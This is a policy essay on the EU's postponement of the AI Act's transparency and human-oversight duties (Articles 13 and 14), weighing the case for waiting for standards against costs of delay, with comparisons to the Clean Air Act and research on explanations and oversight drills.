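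An organisation that runs AI agents could do the same by inserting a staged incident into the stream of transcripts, perhaps a harmless replay of the July attack. It could record how long someone takes to notice, whether that person has the authority to stop the run, and how long it takes to inform those affected. A drill in the Philadelphia case would have tested all three steps. The organisation would have to vary the incidents, because staff and monitors that have learned to recognise last year's attack may miss a new one.

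Green's proposal is compatible with this. Before adopting an algorithm, a government agency would have to show that the algorithm suits the task and that evidence supports the planned form of human oversight, and submit both claims to public review. The disagreement is then mostly about the burden of proof. Most of the policies Green reviewed let an agency assume that its overseers are effective until something goes wrong. Under Green's proposal, an agency whose staff kept missing staged errors would have to redesign the job or do without the algorithm.

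## Should rules wait for tools? The European Union's postponement

Green proposes requiring government agencies to show that their human oversight of an algorithm works before they use it. The EU's AI Act similarly requires companies that develop AI systems for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, to make those systems transparent and open to human oversight. The requirement was due to apply for these uses from 2 August 2026. Six days before then, a new regulation postponed it by 16 months, mainly because the technical standards companies had expected to follow were not ready.

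### What Articles 13 and 14 require

Article 13 requires the provider (the company that develops the system) to make the system transparent enough for the deployer (the organisation that uses it) to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must also supply instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and arrangements for human oversight. If the system can produce information that helps explain its output, the instructions must describe that ability. Article 13 doesn't expressly require every system to explain every output, so it requires less than the EU Court did in the Dun & Bradstreet case.

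Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee the system effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate, the provider must enable them to understand the system's limits, notice faults, interpret its output, override it and stop it safely. The provider must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. These requirements roughly match two of Sterz and colleagues' conditions for effective oversight: knowledge of the system and the power to change what it does.

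Neither article states how much transparency is enough or how to measure whether oversight is effective. The EU left those details to technical standards.

### The missed deadlines

A harmonised standard is a European technical standard that gives companies a legal presumption of compliance if they follow it. Two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, write these standards at the European Commission's request. According to its *General FAQ*, the Commission then checks each standard against the Act, and the presumption begins once it lists the standard in the Official Journal, where the EU publishes its laws. Following a standard is voluntary, but a company that doesn't must show in some other way that it complies.

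The Commission requested the standards in May 2023, while legislators were still negotiating the Act, and set a deadline of April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and then a second one, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025). The research service dates the second deadline to August 2025. A presentation published by the Council of the EU gives August 2026, which is more plausible because the Commission renewed its request only in June 2025. In October 2025 the two organisations adopted emergency measures, aiming to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes the measures, which included a small drafting group to finish six of the most delayed drafts.

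That was too late for August. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed amending the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. The high-risk duties would start 6 or 12 months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other tools were available, and no later than a set date for each group of systems. The Council, which represents the national governments, and the European Parliament preferred fixed dates.

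The legal text is the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). It records that Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026 and the Council approved the law on 29 June. The regulation bears the date 8 July, appeared on 24 July and took effect on 27 July. It sets two new dates:

- 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses listed in the Act, including hiring, credit scoring and law enforcement;
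- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. The earlier date for these was August 2027.

Two recitals explain the postponement. Recital 2 attributes "a compliance burden that is heavier than expected" to late standards and the late creation of national supervision. Recital 40, in the version on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, adds that official guidance and the Commission's substitute specifications were also late. It concludes that these delays put the duties at risk and would raise costs so much that keeping the original date is not justified.

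The legislators did not change the wording of Articles 13 and 14. The list of amendments in the signed text published by the Council of the EU (2026) goes straight from Article 11 to Article 17. The Commission may later limit the duties in those two articles for some products if another safety law protects people at least as well.

By October 2026 only one of the requested standards, EN 18286, had acquired legal force. Digital Policy Alert, a database of regulation, dates its adoption to 12 July and its listing in the Official Journal to 14 October. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says the standard covers quality management (how a company organises and documents its work), which is the subject of Article 17. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a July data sheet from Luxembourg's standards body, lists the others as drafts, and the Parliament's research service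 found them still in development in October.

| Subject | State in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Quality management (Article 17) | Published and legally recognised |
| Transparency (Article 13) | Draft |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | Draft |
| Logging | Draft |
| Risk management, cybersecurity, bias, quality of datasets | Drafts |

The same data sheet lists an international specification on explainability and interpretability, published in 2025. Following it creates no presumption of compliance, but its publication makes it harder to claim that companies had no written guidance on explanations.

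### The argument for waiting

DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026), a position paper by a technology trade association, argued in February for a delay. It cited missing standards, pending guidance and national authorities that were still being set up, and concluded, "Without this infrastructure, compliance is not realistically possible."

Some well-known scientists had earlier opposed explanation requirements in general. In January 2018 the computer scientist Pedro Domingos wrote on Twitter that the GDPR would make deep learning illegal by requiring algorithms to explain their output. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told *Wired* later that year that it would be "a complete disaster" if regulators insisted on explanations. He argued that people can't explain most of their own decisions either, and that regulators should judge systems by how they perform. Ghassemi and colleagues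 hold a similar view of hospital models.

Put together, the argument runs as follows.

1. A law should not punish people for failing to do what they cannot do.
2. To comply with Articles 13 and 14, a company needs tools: a way to make its system understandable and controllable, a way to check that it has done enough, and an authority that can answer its questions.
3. Some of these tools did not exist in August 2026.
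4. If the duties applied anyway, some companies would produce paperwork that only looks like compliance, some would withdraw useful systems, and some would take the legal risk, which large firms can best afford.
5. These effects would do more harm than a delay would.
6. The duties should therefore wait until the tools exist.

The opening premise has a long history in legal thought. In *The Morality of Law* (1964), the philosopher Lon Fuller argued that one way a ruler can fail to make law at all is to demand the impossible. He compared such a ruler to a teacher who stretches pupils by asking for more than they can do. The teacher can praise them for getting halfway, but an official enforcing an impossible law must either punish people unjustly or ignore the breach, which shows everyone that the law is not serious.

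Sham compliance is a realistic danger. A company that doesn't know what "transparent enough" means might attach a heat map to every X-ray its system reads, because heat maps are easy to produce and look like explanations. The company would then have a document to show an inspector without having made patients any safer. In Jabbour's experiment, clinicians who saw such maps still followed biased models.

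Compliance takes a larger share of a small firm's revenue than of a large one's. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, reports that the Commission first put the maximum cost of compliance at €10,000 per company and later accepted that it could be higher. Even €10,000 is 5% of annual sales for a firm that sells €200,000 of software a year, but 0.001% for one that sells €1 billion. Without a standard to follow, a small firm must also pay a lawyer to interpret the Act, whereas a large firm already has lawyers on staff.

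The risk of losing useful systems deserves the most weight. If a hospital's software finds strokes that doctors miss, and its maker withdraws it because uncertainty makes it fear a fine, those strokes will go undetected. That harm counts too, though a refused loan or a wrongly rejected job application is easier to picture.

### Four meanings of "tool"

Much of the argument's force comes from the word "tools", which can mean at least four things. Hinton and Domingos meant scientific methods, while DIGITALEUROPE meant standards, guidance and authorities. Someone who agrees with one of these claims can easily accept the other without noticing the difference.

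| Kind of tool | Example | Missing in summer 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific method | A faithful way to explain a model's output | For large language models, largely; for most models that work on tables of data, no |
| Product | Software that a lender can buy to find the reasons for a refusal | No for credit, though quality varies |
| Technical standard | An agreed test of whether human oversight is effective | Yes, for both articles |
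| Working authority | A national regulator with staff to inspect systems and answer questions | In many countries |

The two recitals justify the postponement with the reasons in the last two rows. DIGITALEUROPE's paper reports that EU countries had to name their enforcement authorities by August 2025, that only a limited number had done so by February 2026, and that several authorities did not expect to be fully able to enforce the Act before 2027. Neither the recitals nor the paper claims that companies lacked a scientific method for explaining or overseeing their systems.

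These gaps make compliance harder and riskier, but not impossible. DIGITALEUROPE itself describes standards as voluntary, though most companies prefer to use them. A company without a standard can still write honest instructions, test its system with the people who will use it, and build in a way to stop it. It can't be sure that a regulator will accept the result. That is a fair complaint, but the usual remedy is lenient enforcement at first or official guidance, and neither requires suspending the duty.

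The EU has used that remedy elsewhere in the same Act. Rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have applied since August 2025, although the Commission hasn't even requested standards for them. Companies can follow a code of practice instead. It gives no presumption of compliance, but the Commission presents it as a practical tool comparable to standards. The duty to mark AI-generated content also has no harmonised standard in prospect, and legislators gave the makers of existing systems only four extra months to comply. They could have treated Articles 13 and 14 the same way, although the variety of high-risk systems would have made a single code hard to write.

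Article 14 does have a scientific gap, which received much less attention. In experiments with hospital staff and online workers, people often failed to notice when a system was wrong, and explanations seldom helped. Nobody has a reliable method for "effective" oversight that a standards committee could adopt. The committee may still finish its standard, because it can specify training, warnings and a stop button. The delay was meant to prevent sham compliance, but a provider that followed such a standard would be presumed to comply even if its overseers missed most of the errors.

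### Choosing a different system

The usual reply to the argument is that companies can choose a different model. A lender that cannot explain its neural network can use a scorecard, and on data like FICO's it would probably lose little or no accuracy. The CFPB used this reasoning when it told US lenders that complexity is no excuse. Fuller's principle protects people from duties they cannot meet, but the duty here falls on the company, and its inability to explain one model doesn't show that it can't comply.

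This seems right to me wherever a simpler system works about as well. It is also a reply to Domingos, whose prediction treated a duty on certain uses as a ban on a technology. The GDPR has applied since 2018, and European companies still use deep learning, partly because the duty to explain covers only some decisions and partly because enforcement was weak for years.

The reply is weaker when the alternatives are worse, as with chest X-rays, which can't be read with a scorecard. The provider could still choose not to sell its system, and many laws work this way. A drug company, for example, can't sell a drug until it can show that the drug is safe. But refusing a drug leaves some patients untreated, and regulators take that into account. A rule on AI should also weigh the harm of keeping a system off the market. The answer will differ between a system that finds tumours and one that ranks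 job applicants, since an employer without the ranking system can go back to reading applications.

A lender with a five-line scorecard would still have faced the problem that the recitals describe, with no transparency standard to follow and perhaps no authority to ask. But it would have had much less reason to worry, because anyone can see whether a scorecard is transparent. The lack of a standard creates uncertainty mainly about systems whose transparency is hard to judge, and companies have some choice about whether to use such systems.

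### Cars, catalysts and rules that came first

Another reply is that rules can lead to new tools. The classic example is the US Clean Air Act of 1970. Congress required new cars to emit 90% less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons (unburnt fuel) than 1970 models from the 1975 model year, with a similar cut in nitrogen oxides from the 1976 model year. No carmaker then mass-produced a car that could meet these limits.

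The law allowed for the possibility that the tools would not be ready. A carmaker could ask for one extra year, but it had to show that it had made every good-faith effort, that effective technology was not available, and that a delay was essential to the public interest or to public health and welfare. Several carmakers applied in 1972, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) refused. In *International Harvester v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), a federal appeals court sent the decision back to the agency, partly because it thought wrongly refusing a delay would do more harm than wrongly granting one. The EPA then granted the year, but it set interim limits for 1975 cars that were stricter than the existing ones, and stricter still in California.

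To meet the interim limits, carmakers fitted most 1975 models with catalytic converters, which turn exhaust gases into less harmful ones. Congress postponed the full limits more than once. The hydrocarbon limit first applied to 1980 models, five years late, and the carbon monoxide limit to 1981 models, six years late. Congress also loosened the nitrogen oxide limit from 0.4 to 1.0 grams per mile.

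Both sides can cite this history. The carmakers were right that they could not meet the original dates, and the court's worry about a rigid deadline was reasonable. But the technology arrived within a few years of a law that required it, after decades in which few buyers had paid extra for a cleaner exhaust. The interim limit kept pressure on the carmakers during the delay. Like Fuller's teacher, the EPA could accept partial success without pretending it was full compliance.

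The kind of tool also matters. The engineer Eugene Houdry had developed a catalytic converter in the 1950s, but leaded petrol ruined it. The scientific principle was therefore known by 1970. Carmakers still lacked a durable, affordable product, and drivers lacked unleaded petrol, which the EPA required larger filling stations to sell from 1974. The law forced companies to build a product and a supply network around known chemistry. This is much weaker evidence that a deadline can produce a scientific discovery, such as a faithful account of everything a large language model computes.

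Car emissions are also easier to measure than explanations. Emissions can be measured in grams per mile, but explanations have no such unit, and the partial tests of faithfulness can produce different results for the same method. When a rule relies on a measure, companies design their products to do well on it. In an extreme case that the EPA made public in 2015, Volkswagen diesel cars had software that recognised the laboratory test and switched on the full emission controls only during it. Without a good test, a deadline for "transparent" AI might mostly produce better-looking explanations. A more promising rule would require something that an outsider can count, such as the share of staged errors that a system's overseers catch.

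### Does better guidance produce better explanations?

The case for waiting assumes that companies will explain their systems better once they have detailed instructions. Nadia Nahar and Christian Kästner, software researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, worked with colleagues on two experiments relevant to this assumption.

*Regulating Explainability in Machine Learning Applications* (2024) describes how a team of researchers with backgrounds in AI and in policy spent ten weeks writing a policy on explanations. Each week they revised the draft, tried to comply with it or get around it, and judged together how well it had worked. The drafts improved, and the team found that it had to discuss what would count as evidence of compliance while it was still writing the rules. Tests with human participants were an important kind of evidence. The team concluded that even students with little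 experience of policy could write a useful policy in a moderate time. This is one team's account of its own work, with no comparison group, but it is some evidence against the view that such rules must take years to write.

The second experiment, *Beyond Accuracy, SHAP, and Anchors* (2025), tested whether guidance changes what developers do. The 124 participants had to design explanations for a system that screens patients for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, and provide evidence that they had complied with a policy. The researchers expected the form and specificity of the guidance to matter, but varying them had little effect. Participants generally struggled to write good explanations and to comply. The researchers think one reason was that participants failed to imagine what people without technical training need to know, and they recommend changes in how developers are taught.

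This result weakens the case for waiting, because a finished transparency standard may not improve explanations much. It also weakens the case for applying the duty on time, because developers who struggle with detailed guidance would probably not have done better with only the text of Article 13.

The experiment was limited to a single product, and participants faced neither a regulator nor the loss of a sale. A company at risk of a fine might hire someone who understands patients. The ten-week exercise also suggests a rule requiring developers to report the results of a test on real users instead of describing the explanation. Developers who can't imagine what patients need to know could then ask them. Neither experiment tested whether such a rule would work.

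### What a delay costs

The most obvious drawback of the postponement is that, for 16 more months, people will deal with high-risk systems that don't have to meet the new duties. Other laws still protect them to a degree. Someone refused a loan can rely on the GDPR if the decision was fully automated, and perhaps on Article 86. But these laws let people ask about a decision after it has been made, while Articles 13 and 14 were meant to prevent bad decisions.

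The delay also has a longer effect, because under the Act a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt from them unless its design changes significantly. Recital 39 extends this exemption to further copies of the same type and model. The exemption has no end date for systems sold to private buyers, although the Act treats systems meant for public authorities separately. If 100 new types of system reached the market each month and companies used each for five years (both figures are invented), the postponement would exempt 1,600 more types, the last of them until late 2032. In practice many AI systems change often, so fewer would keep the exemption for so long. But the rule still gives providers a reason to release a system before December 2027 and to avoid improving it much afterwards.

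Delay may also weaken the incentive to build the missing tools. If the duties start only once the standards exist, anyone who wants the duties delayed has a reason to let the drafting drag on, and companies affected by the Act supply many of the experts who draft the standards. The Commission's proposal carried some of this risk, but limited it by setting latest possible dates for the duties to start. The telecoms associations Connect Europe and GSMA wanted the duties to start a year after the standards were in place. The Council and Parliament removed most of the incentive to draft slowly by fixing the dates.

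There is no proof that anyone drafted slowly on purpose. DIGITALEUROPE attributes the delay to the novelty and complexity of the subject and notes that work could begin in earnest only after the Act was adopted. But CEN and CENELEC adopted the emergency measures in mid-October 2025, when August 2026 was still the legal date and the Commission had not yet proposed to move it, which suggests that deadlines matter. This is a single episode, however, and a plan to postpone may already have been widely known in Brussels.

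Companies also learned from the postponement that waiting can save money, and they will remember this when the next deadline approaches. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) shows that by 13 May, less than three months before the original August date, the Council had promised to approve the final text. Any firm that had prepared for August had by then spent most of the money, while a competitor that had done nothing in the hope of a delay had saved it.

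A small group can write standards faster than a large committee, but fewer people can see what it is doing. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published in late November, reports that the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, had asked the Commission for more openness about this work. Her request matters particularly for Articles 13 and 14, because deciding what counts as "effective" oversight is a choice about people's rights, and the people affected, such as hospital patients and job applicants, rarely sit on technical committees.

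### Critics on both sides

Consumer and human rights groups, several of them listed in Niestadt's briefing, objected that the delay left people unprotected. The European consumer organisation BEUC was concerned about the postponement and about other changes that it thought went far beyond targeted modification. Joshua Franco of Amnesty Tech warned that the package would further weaken transparency requirements that were already weak. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, with LobbyControl, called the package "an unprecedented attack on digital rights". This description is hard to reconcile with a law that left Articles 13 and 14 intact, but the groups were criticising the wider package, including changes to data protection. In November 2026, civil society groups were still urging EU leaders to back full enforcement, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

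Their best point is that the Commission published too little evidence to judge whether the delay would do more good than harm. It estimated that changing the dates would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million. But it did not carry out a separate impact assessment, on the grounds that the amendments were technical, so there is no matching estimate of the harm to people who apply for jobs or loans.

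From the other direction, Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding and that the changes are "more cosmetic than real", so the EU has only delayed the problem. This criticism exposes a weakness in the case for postponement. Delay lets legislators avoid deciding whether the duties are unreasonable or the standards are just late. They should change any unreasonable duty, because it will be just as unreasonable in December 2027. If a duty is reasonable and only the standards are late, they should explain why companies can't start without them.

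DIGITALEUROPE also objected, because a package with a deadline left legislators no room to examine the details. It wanted the EU to pass the delay quickly as a separate law and take its time over the rest. Smaller companies that answered the Commission's consultation asked mainly for support tools, guidance and simpler compliance rather than legal changes, so they wanted the missing tools more than the extra time.

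Some outside opinion was more favourable. Daniel Schnurr of the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a think tank, considered the longer timeline reasonable. The EU's data protection authorities supported the general aim of fixing the Act's practical problems but opposed removing some duties on registration and staff training.

### When the argument justifies a delay

The argument from missing tools is sound in some circumstances, and the disputes above suggest what they are.

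- The company cannot meet the duty by choosing another system that does the job about as well.
- Someone can name the missing tool, and a particular body is responsible for delivering it by a particular date. "The science isn't ready" doesn't qualify, because nobody can say when it will be.
- The delay ends on a fixed date, whether or not the tool has arrived.
- The parts of the duty that need no new tool apply in the meantime, as the interim limits did for cars.
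- Going without the system would hurt people more than using it without the safeguard.

The argument for waiting fails when a company has chosen a black box for a task that a readable model could do, or when the missing tool would make compliance easier but isn't required for it. It also fails when the harm is serious and hard to reverse. If no one can oversee a system that helps police decide whom to arrest, that is a reason not to use it until someone can.

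The EU's postponement meets some of these conditions. Legislators named the missing standards and authorities and fixed the new dates, but they did not distinguish between systems with good alternatives and systems without them. A lender, which could often use a scorecard instead, got 16 extra months, while the maker of an X-ray reader, which has no such alternative, got only 12. They also suspended duties that needed no standard. In August 2026, a provider could have written down its system's purpose, accuracy and known weaknesses, and given users a way to override and stop it. A narrower law could have kept these duties and postponed only the formal assessment and the fines for borderline cases. Such a law would have been harder to draft in a few months, which is perhaps the best excuse for the broader postponement.

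The new date may also be too tight. DIGITALEUROPE estimates that companies need at least 12 months after the Commission lists a standard to build it into their products. For the duties that begin on 2 December 2027, the Commission would have had to list the standards by 2 December 2026, and by October it had listed one. That standard took three months to go from adoption to listing. At the same pace, a transparency standard finished at the end of December 2026 would gain legal force in early April 2027, leaving companies eight months. They could then ask for more time on the same grounds as in 2026.
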